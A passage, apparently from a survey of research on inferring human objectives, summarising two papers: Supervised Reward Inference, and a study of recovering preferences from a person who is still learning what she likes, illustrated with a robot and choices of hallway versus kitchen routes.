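*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the planner and trains a network to predict objectives directly from behaviour, using examples labelled with the true objective. The behaviour can include clumsy attempts and even gestures that only indicate what someone wants. The researchers prove that, with unlimited data and under standard assumptions, the method makes the best guess that the behaviour allows. It came close to the highest possible score on an earlier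 test with suboptimal behaviour and did well in simulated tasks with a robot arm.

The method works only if people behave the same way when the robot is in use as they did in the training data, and if someone already knows what the people in that data wanted. Researchers can meet the second condition by assigning the objectives, as in many of the user studies described earlier. But if they tell participants to prefer the kitchen route, nobody in the data will be taking it out of habit, so the network will have no examples for learning to distinguish habit from preference.

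*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone who tries several kinds of film before she realises that she enjoys thrillers. The robot sees what she chooses but not how much she enjoys it. The paper analyses two kinds of learner mathematically.

The first kind can explore in any way, as long as her average loss compared with always making the best choice shrinks towards zero. The robot can then do almost as well as she does by assuming that her latest choice is her favourite. But the researchers prove that no method can reliably work out from her behaviour how much more she likes one option than another.

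The second kind follows the Boltzmann model, using estimates of her own preferences that become more accurate over time. The robot can recover the strength of her preferences by counting her choices. Say she prefers the hallway to the kitchen by 1 point and β is 1, but she splits her first 20 trips evenly because she doesn't know her preference yet. The robot would typically estimate the difference at 0.78 points from her first 100 trips and at 0.98 from her first 1,000. It has to know β and the total of all the scores in advance to turn the counts into scores.

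Both results depend on her eventually finding out what she likes. If she tried the kitchen route in her first week, found it good enough and never walked down the hallway, she and the robot may never learn that she would have preferred the hallway.
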